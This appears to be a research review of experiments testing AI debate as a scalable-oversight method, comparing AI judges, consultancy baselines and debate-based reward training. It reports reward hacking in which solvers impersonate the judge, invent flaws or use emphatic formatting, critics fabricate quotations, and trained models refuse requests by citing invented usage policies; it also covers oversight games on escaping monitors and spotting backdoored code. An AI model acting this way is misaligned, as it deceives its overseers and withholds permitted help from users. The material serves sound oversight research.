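Researchers can afford to have AI judges read thousands of debates, so experiments with them cover more tasks and baselines than experiments with people. Most have found that debate beats assigned consultancy. Results against harder baselines range from large gains to losses, depending on what the judge can see and what it can work out without help.

### Debates about a hidden source

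The hidden-story experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues, also used AI judges. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which chose each speech from 16 drafts. AI judges were right 48% of the time from the question alone, 54% after assigned consultancy and 76% after a debate. AI judges given the story were right 92.5% of the time. By the break-even formula, a label from a judge with the story is worth about 2.8 labels from a debate and should cost less.

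Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters of varying skill. Models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, so better debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When consultants chose from more drafts, however, they improved most at defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell. Picking the draft a judge is most likely to approve is a mild version of training against that judge, so these results are weak evidence that such training would harm accuracy less in debate than in assigned consultancy.

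That hint depends on the software that verified quotations. Without it, a debater defending a wrong answer could have invented a different plot. Letting the judge check a few facts itself would only partly replace the software, since the judge might confirm a true but irrelevant claim and then side with the debater who made it.

### When nothing is hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, graduate-level science, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

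Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine. The comparison with direct question answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
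| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so on questions where no information was hidden from the judge, it had no disadvantage that debate could correct. The two middle judges are therefore the real test of oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all compared with answering directly. This is disappointing because direct answering is one of the easier baselines to beat.

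They also compared open versions of both protocols. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was equally accurate with both, and the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

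Plain accuracy undervalues what debate did here. The stronger model answered 84% of the text questions correctly with nothing hidden, so if debate makes the judge reject an additional 4% of the right answers, the judge has to catch an additional 21% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy level. That trade would still raise Youden's index by 0.17 and give a model training on the verdicts a much clearer signal.

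Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did giving the judge six worked examples. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate mainly when the article was hidden from it. When the judge could see the article, it depended less on the debaters' arguments.

### When the stronger model pulls further ahead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight deteriorates as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in these two roles. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a malicious function in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer. In Debate, the overseer is the judge and wins by choosing the right answer.

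They measured general ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. A 400-point lead means that people would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed across such a gap, allowing the developer to bridge it in several steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one:

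| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite this as evidence that debate does best of the four games at a fixed gap. But a judge who flips a coin picks the right side in half of all debates, whereas a player making random moves almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimated success rate is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, and it approaches 50% as the gap widens.

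The slopes are more encouraging. On three of the four question sets, judges with greater general ability did better, while more capable debaters did not fool them more often. If that holds, replacing the judge with a better model would help even as the debaters improve. But a developer cannot tell from comparing debate with Mafia whether the same judge would have done just as well without a debate.

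### A critic that is free to agree

In the debates described so far, one debater always had to attack the answer, even when it was right. Elasky and colleagues removed that requirement. One model proposes a solution, and a critic (a copy of the same model) decides whether it agrees before the two exchange speeches. The judge, a smaller or older model from the same family, then decides whether the solution is correct. The critic's choice gives the judge evidence that a side assigned by the experimenter would not.

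A May 2026 paper reports experiments with five pairings of models. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems and two on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The table gives the stronger model's lead over the weaker one when each solves the tasks alone, how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, and debate's lead over open consultancy.

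| Stronger model / judge | Lead in solving tasks (points) | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic | Debate's lead (macro-F1 × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 32 | 98–100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 50 | 78–88% | 91–100% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 9 | 94–99% | 97–98% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 9 | 67–82% | 16–31% | 1.4 |
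| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 13 | 61–67% | 25–53% | −0.2 |

Only the top three of the five leads are statistically significant. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues treat the 7.3-point lead under the simpler judge prompt as the more reliable estimate.

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. In a rough reconstruction from the published figures, Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 95% of the right programs under either protocol, but the share of wrong programs it accepted fell from about 62% after open consultancy to 33% after debate. Youden's index rose from 0.34 to 0.62, which makes one debate label worth about 3.4 consultancy labels. That ratio is probably too high, because it comes from the prompt that hurt the baseline.

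The transcripts suggest why. A judge that hears only the proposer's explanation recognises more of the correct solutions but is also more likely to accept wrong ones. A useful critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input that breaks the program or a grid that does not fit the proposed rule. Critics usually erred by agreeing with a wrong answer, and seldom invented faults in correct ones.

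Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and this first message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who only wants a verdict can therefore skip the rebuttals, although Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

In this protocol, the debaters write freely and the judge reads everything, whereas the protocols in the theory narrow the argument round by round. The solutions are also short enough for a critic to point directly to the flaw. The lack of benefit from extra rounds is therefore weak evidence about tasks too long for the judge to read. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of free-form debate.

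### Mathematics, and a harder baseline

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June, added three pairings on hard competition mathematics. They report that debate helped in five of the eight combinations of models and task, using open consultancy as the baseline. Their scores also permit a comparison with answer-only judging:

| Macro-F1 × 100 | Answer-only judging | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
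|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
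| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The choice of baseline matters most in mathematics. Open consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its solution, lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points compared with answer-only judging. For gpt-oss, debate beat open consultancy by 6 points but scored slightly below answer-only judging, so its apparent success came from reversing the harm done by consultancy. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate led open consultancy by 15.5 points but answer-only judging by only 4.9, or 6.8 with a single critique.

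Debate clearly helped in four of the eight rows compared with answer-only judging. In the other four, one critique changed the score by between −2.3 and +2.3 points, and the full debate lowered the weakest judge's mathematics score by 5 points. The largest gains were on logic puzzles, where debate has not yet been compared with a baseline that uses the critic's compute in another way.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, raised two objections in the discussion of the post. The first was that macro-F1 might favour debate because debate judges accept and reject in more equal proportions. In response, Elasky and colleagues calculated how judges would score if they accepted solutions at random at the observed rates. On the larger Qwen pairing's programming problems, such judges would score 49.8 at debate's acceptance rate and 48.7 at consultancy's. That gap is about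 one point, while the measured gap was 14. Youden's index, which is zero for any random judge, also improved significantly in all five successful cases. Plain accuracy rose by less, from 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing in mathematics to about 11 for the two logic pairings.

His other objection was that when the critic is free to agree, the setup is a more elaborate grader, not a debate. The distinction doesn't matter to someone buying labels, who wants a better grader. It matters more for safety, because debate is supposed to work by having an honest debater expose a dishonest one, and no debater in these experiments had a reason to deceive the judge.

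### Judges that already know most of the answers

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges read their Claude Opus 4.5 debates about little-known technologies. Each judge saw the debates on all 100 questions in both orders, and answered once before reading and once after.

| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
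| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

GPT-5.2's gain comes to about 11 verdicts out of 200. Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after assigned consultancy, which was slightly worse than after debate. The difference between the two protocols was not significant, so here debate did not clearly beat even the easiest baseline.

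The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgements, with weaker AI models, which did not. Comparing their gains is a little misleading, because people started near 50% and had far more room to improve. After a debate, people were right less than 60% of the time, while each of the larger AI judges was right at least 84% of the time before reading anything. A developer who wants labels for these questions would do best to ask the AI judge without a debate.

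Carro and colleagues also tried to give AI judges prejudices by instructing them to hold a true or false general belief about each technology. Sonnet 4 became more set in its instructed view after a debate, and its accuracy with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief may only be following its instructions.

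Adding judges did little to improve accuracy. A majority vote among three copies of Sonnet 4 with instructed beliefs was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, which is not a significant change. Requiring the three to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer even when their own was right. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

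The judge's prompt can affect accuracy as much as debate does. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments on controversial claims, AI judges with default settings were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. Judges told to adopt a human-like persona were right 78.5% of the time. That difference of nearly nine points is larger than the seven points that debate added to human accuracy on the COVID-19 claims.

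### Whether the critic's advantage explains the mixed record

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in their three successful pairings. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had responded.

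Five pairings is a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Ranking them by an irrelevant property would still put the three successes on top one time in ten. They also tested other explanations first, including the judge's raw ability and how much better a model is at checking than at solving, which raises the chance that one would fit by luck. The table of pairings does rule out the simple alternative that debate worked where the stronger model had a bigger lead in solving tasks. That lead was smallest for the larger Qwen pairing, where debate worked, and larger for both pairings where it failed.

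The condition on the critic is also nearly a matter of arithmetic. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic itself. If a judge ends up about as accurate as its critic, its improvement must be roughly the gap between the critic's accuracy and the judge's unaided accuracy. The finding is still useful because a developer can measure that gap in advance on a few hundred answers of known correctness, but it doesn't show much about what the argument contributed beyond the critic's vote.

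It is less certain whether the judge needs to check for itself. A judge that blindly copied a better critic would gain just as much accuracy, and one that blindly copied an equally good critic would lose none. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing whether the judge needs to check would require a pairing with a strong critic and a judge that does not check.

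The judge's checking would matter if the critic were often wrong or dishonest, but the evidence that it works in those cases is mixed. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B as the judge had a recall (roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have scored 1 and 0, so Qwen3.5-35B did resist some bad advice. But problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, and the two models may share blind spots because they come from the same family.

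The older results fit the explanation fairly well. Debate has done best when the article is hidden from the judge, which gives the debaters a large advantage. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from debates between copies of itself when it could see everything, while Gemma 7B and Gemma-3-4B were probably too weak to use what they read. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro fit less well, since both judged stronger debaters and gained little. This may be because the debaters were assigned sides. When one debater has to defend each answer, the judge has no vote to copy and must work out which side is right from the arguments alone. Elasky and colleagues say that their test does not apply straightforwardly to that format.

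The results from Carro and colleagues fit this explanation least well. GPT-5.2 gained and GPT-4o did not, although GPT-4o is weaker and so had more to gain from Opus 4.5. But the capability gaps were narrow and were estimated from general leaderboards rather than measured on the questions themselves, so the experiment is a poor test of the explanation.

If the critic is much more capable than the judge, using the critic as the judge is cheaper than debate because it doesn't require a second model. On these tasks, the critic's verdicts would be about as accurate as those of the weaker judge it advises. A developer might still keep the weaker judge because they trust it more, but its value then depends on how well it resists a critic that argues for the wrong verdict. The open-critic experiments measured this resistance only when the critic was honestly mistaken, not when it was trying to mislead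 the judge.

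## Debate as a training signal

So far, judges have mostly evaluated answers from models that were not trained against them. Reinforcement learning makes the answers a judge approves more common, including wrong ones.

A protocol can add little to a judge's accuracy before training and still determine whether training succeeds. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. In four of those 40, it claims the question is flawed, and the judge always accepts this. A critic that exposes only this trick improves the judge's accuracy by four points, which a small test could easily miss. But the trick gets full reward and works on almost any question, so training makes the model use it more often. Once half of the answers use it, the same critic improves the judge's accuracy by 50 points.

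### How approval drifts away from accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, recorded this drift in a small (4-billion-parameter) Qwen3 model. The model answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

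| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge approved | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Youden's index | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the other two rows come from one of those runs. A label's value is roughly proportional to the square of Youden's index, so a verdict on the trained model's answers is about 1/28 as valuable as a verdict on the original model's answers.

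Rewarding approval caused the gap between approval and accuracy to widen. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same training method and data, the gap stayed almost exactly the same and accuracy rose by three points. The usual explanation that judges like long answers does not fit, because the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average.

More judges did not solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had no part in the training accepted 57% of the original model's wrong answers and 77% of the trained model's. Zhou also tried a panel of three judges from different model families, counting an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it, but the panel's acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 44% to 55%. After training directly against such a panel, the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong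 answers.

The artificial set-up explains much of the effect's size. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, it got 84% of questions right and the gap was under nine points. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model drifted in only three of five runs. Judge hacking is therefore not inevitable, and it is mainly a danger on tasks where the model is often wrong.

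Zhou found a simple way to make the judge accept fewer wrong answers without a critic. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. In further training runs, the judge solved each question without seeing the model's answer and rewarded a match. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed flat. The method also requires a judge that can solve the problems, and this one could solve 93% of them. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made an 8-billion-parameter judge harder to fool but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to fool. The method is essentially direct question answering followed by a comparison. Debate should have to beat this baseline wherever the judge can do most of the task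 itself, though the baseline is of little use elsewhere.

A judge that does well on a fixed test can still be hacked. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of judge to imitate gpt-oss-120B, one that reasons before scoring and one that scores immediately. The two matched gpt-oss-120B about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but differed greatly as sources of reward. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges earned rising scores from them while their scores from gpt-oss-120B began to fall. Models trained against the reasoning judges kept scoring well with gpt-oss-120B, but did so by refusing requests and citing invented usage policies. When GPT-4.1 judged creative writing, an 8-billion-parameter model that used these refusals beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

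### Training debaters on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first positive result from training debaters. In the hidden-story set-up, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated copies of itself, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts judged the debates. The model wrote two alternatives for each speech, and training favoured the one that led to higher judge confidence.

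Training a model to debate made the judge four percentage points more accurate. Training the same model as an assigned consultant made it more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy. With training, the debater nearly doubled the number of words it quoted from the story. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debater's tactics also worked about equally well on GPT-4o, which had not served as judge in training, while the consultant's worked much less well. This suggests that the consultant had learned the weaknesses of the judge used in training.

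Arnesen and colleagues then looked for the source of debate's advantage by changing what the judge saw:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One assigned consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides, without either replying to the other, accounted for seven of the nine points between the first row and the last. Debates with one speech per side were about as accurate as debates with two.

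The debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment measured whether training improved the judge's verdicts. It could not show whether training with debate produces a model that gives better answers by itself, which is the result a developer would want.

### Debate against a single AI judge

Kenton and colleagues ran that test at Google DeepMind and published it in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

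One model played two roles, solver and critic. A round of training went as follows:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
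4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The baseline left out the second step, so the judge saw only the question and the solution. This is AI-feedback training with answer-only judging, a much more demanding comparison than assigned consultancy. A third version replaced the judge with an automatic check against the correct answer. The researchers used correct answers for training only in that version, but they used them to measure all three on problems outside the training set:

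| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single AI judge | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate scored 2.11 points higher than the single judge, and ground-truth training scored 4.67 points higher than the single judge. The headline performance gap recovered is 2.11 divided by 4.67, or 45%.

The 45% depends on the choice of floor. Weak-to-strong experiments measure from the weak model's own performance, which here would be the judge's 66.7% on the held-out problems. From that floor, the single judge recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%, a difference of two correct answers per hundred questions. The 45% is therefore not comparable with scores from weak-to-strong training.

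The evidence for those two questions is decent but not overwhelming. It comes from three runs with the single judge, four with debate and one with ground truth. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

### What happened after the peak

Comparing peak accuracy overstates how well the single-judge baseline would work in practice. With the single judge, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept climbing. With debate, accuracy rose more slowly and then stayed near its peak. The researchers could locate each peak only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer would see the reward going up and have no reason to stop training.

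Kenton and colleagues found the same divergence in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The correlation fell steadily under the baseline but persisted for much longer under debate.

In the baseline, the solver's most common trick was to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same pattern of hacking.

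A simpler fix for such a crude trick would be to penalise any text written to look as if it came from the judge, and that might work for a while. But the DeepMind team thinks strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it, however intelligent the source, so the solver would probably find another trick. Kenton and colleagues did try two other remedies without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

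When they trained on a fifth of the data, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They think hacks spread so easily because a weakness in the judge is much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

### A weaker judge needs more debate

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a restricted judge, which could not reason in private and had to explain its verdict in fewer than 50 words. It probably could not solve many of the problems itself and had to rely on what the debaters wrote. They also added a version in which the solver replies to the critique.

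With the handicapped judge, debate with a reply did best, debate without one came second and the single judge came last, both in how long the judge stayed reliable and in the solver's accuracy. The reply made no difference with the standard judge. With a reply, the handicapped judge nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge achieved without one.

This supports the idea that debate matters more as the judge gets weaker. But an extra round of debate helped about as much as letting a small model think before it answered, and a developer would normally try the thinking first.

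The debates were poor. With the handicapped judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the solver replied in capital letters. The solutions still improved, and the developer keeps only the solution at deployment.

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Its accuracy began much lower, but training brought it back to about the same peak as before, and debate was again more robust than the single judge. This shows that the reward can override an instruction. It is weak evidence about whether the reward could override a hidden goal acquired through training, which would be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

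### The critic can hack the judge too

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The likely reason is that when the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both get a reward near zero, so the solver has no difference to learn from.

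The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to anticipate every attack. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, although at 150 the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default end in a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players.

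One version of the prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to attack. With a reward of 1 − r, the critic gets no reward for agreeing with a good solution.

The word limit has its own drawback, because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. It may also be hard to set for other tasks. The researchers could see accuracy collapse and adjust the limit, but on a task without correct answers to check against, a developer would have to guess the limit or tune it on a different task.

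A further experiment suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. The researchers kept the solutions fixed and used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. When trained to classify solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do so reasonably well, but when trained to convince the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. So the model could often tell which solutions were wrong, but it had trouble getting the weaker judge to agree.

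Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, yet the solver's accuracy went up. A worked example shows how both can happen. Suppose the solver is right 80% of the time, and the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 84%. After the critic learns to mislead it, the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 43%, but a right solution is still six times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. Training therefore still favors right solutions, though with a weaker signal, until the two acceptance rates meet.

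Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the results to the tasks. Wells and colleagues used easier problems on which their model and judge had little left to learn, so they capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens to make room for improvement. A developer cannot tell from either experiment how long a judge in that condition would remain usable.

### What the extra accuracy costs

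Kenton and colleagues describe several costs of debate but do not put a number on the total:

- They had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, so each update changed the model less.
- About half of each batch trained the critic, which the developer discards at the end.
- Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak.
- The two roles shared one set of weights and may have interfered with each other. Separate weights would double the memory.
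- The code is more complex and the training harder to get right.

If progress were proportional to the learning rate and to the share of the batch that trains the solver, debate would need eight times as many steps. Real training is not that simple, so eight is only an order-of-magnitude guess. Adding a reply leaves the first solution with only a third of the batch.

Running the judge takes significant compute with or without debate. When Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges, they needed 32 GPUs to train the model and another 32 to run the judge. Adding a critic takes more compute, because it also has to generate text.

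The two-point lead in the DeepMind experiment is over a baseline that used less compute. The baseline had the same judge with the same eight verdicts but no critic, and the critic's compute was not used to give it a larger judge or one that thought for longer. More training steps would not have helped the baseline, since its accuracy was already falling, but a better judge might have.

Another alternative is to have people audit some answers at regular intervals, so that the developer can stop training when accuracy begins to fall and keep most of the baseline's peak accuracy. Detecting a five-point fall with 80% reliability takes about 1,300 checked answers at each checkpoint. A 14-minute expert check costs $21 at the median US rate for science roles, so each checkpoint would cost about $27,000. That is cheap for a large training run, and only the two points would then be left to justify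 debate's cost. For a small run, or for work that takes an expert two hours to check, the audits could cost more than the critic.

In debate's favour, all of these costs end with training, so a model that answers millions of questions after deployment spreads them thinly.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Much of the overhead comes from training the critic alongside the solver, which requires a lower learning rate and takes up half of the batch. In preliminary runs, the DeepMind team avoided both by using a ready-made, fixed critic, but the solvers only matched the single-judge baseline or did worse.

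Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Without training any models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A smaller Qwen model acted as judge and scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring of ten random solutions imitates a solver trained to score well with the judge, and picking the most damaging of ten critiques imitates a critic trained to win. The researchers can vary the strength of each kind of optimization separately without a new training run.

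The experiment used 28 problems from three sources. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, a small example of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this. On logic puzzles, choosing by the judge's score raised accuracy by 20 points even without a critic. Across all three types of task, choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on average.

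Another baseline gave the solver extra thinking tokens to match the length of the debate. Debate still did better on programming and logic puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean proofs don't need debate anyway, but on other tasks that depend on long chains of reasoning, the same tokens may also help more before the solver answers than after.

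A follow-up in the post's discussion distinguished two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with replies. A developer with money for ten critiques should probably average the judge's scores over them.

The study cost about $500 per problem, nearly all of it for the 52,500 calls to Sonnet needed to map out every combination. At about a cent per call, a single debate with one solution, one critique and one reply costs about three cents.

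Neither result settles whether the critic has to learn. The sample was only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment's team says it cannot rule out small benefits from a stronger critic. On half of the programming problems, a stronger critic did help, because its critiques contained a working counterexample. More importantly, picking the best of ten answers to one problem cannot produce a trick that works on all problems, such as impersonating the judge. In a long training run, the solver has time to find arguments that a fixed critic never answers. The two findings would therefore be consistent if a fixed critic is enough under light optimization pressure but fails under heavy pressure. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same solver for the same number of steps against each kind of critic, with the same judge.

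*RLAC* (2025) reports results that favor trained critics, but in a different kind of game. A model writes a short biography, and a critic picks out one fact as probably wrong. A program looks the fact up in Wikipedia. The critic gets the reward if the fact is wrong, and the writer gets it otherwise. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the stated facts were correct after training, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. The critic cut the number of checks from about 439,000 to 77,000. Bold type and capitals don't affect the result of a lookup, so this critic has much less opportunity to cheat. Where a developer can easily check individual claims, a critic that chooses what to check may be more worth training than one that tries to persuade a judge.

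Adding an opponent to training does not always help. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) trained a model to write legal arguments and rewarded it when its arguments survived an opponent's attack. A program verified the citations on both sides. The control was a similar run without the opponent. An independent judge preferred the competitive model's arguments 28 times and the control's 29 times, with nine ties. With a stronger opponent, each model's arguments were preferred 32 times.

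With only 57 decided comparisons, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 62%. Kim also reports an early 29% advantage on 18 cases that disappeared when the number of cases grew to 29. But if the critic helps mainly by preventing judge hacking, there is reason to expect little benefit here, because the control already trained on verifiable rewards that are hard to hack, such as whether its citations were correct.

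### Training with the prover-estimator protocol

The simple debate in the DeepMind experiment has none of the formal guarantees of prover-estimator debate, in which one model splits a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability of each part. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to follow that protocol. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the smallest claims.

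Hardly anything improved. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50%.

Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their evidence does not establish that the failure is structural, because a model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts never reaches the strategic problem that the protocol is meant to solve, and they did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments. Scale was plainly an obstacle, since 120 rounds with the 8-billion-parameter model took four days. A fairer test would begin with models that already split claims sensibly and estimate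 probabilities well.

The failure illustrates the learning problem that *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* emphasises. The classic results on debate are about checking a trained model's answers, not teaching a model to produce them.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Debate training is mainly meant to supervise work that no program can check, and no experiment here has shown that it does so. The DeepMind result comes from one family of models, one private set of mathematics problems and a judge that could solve two-thirds of them. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer to check them against. A critic seldom wins by nitpicking the wording of a mathematics problem, because the judge can work through the solution, but it may often win by nitpicking an essay.

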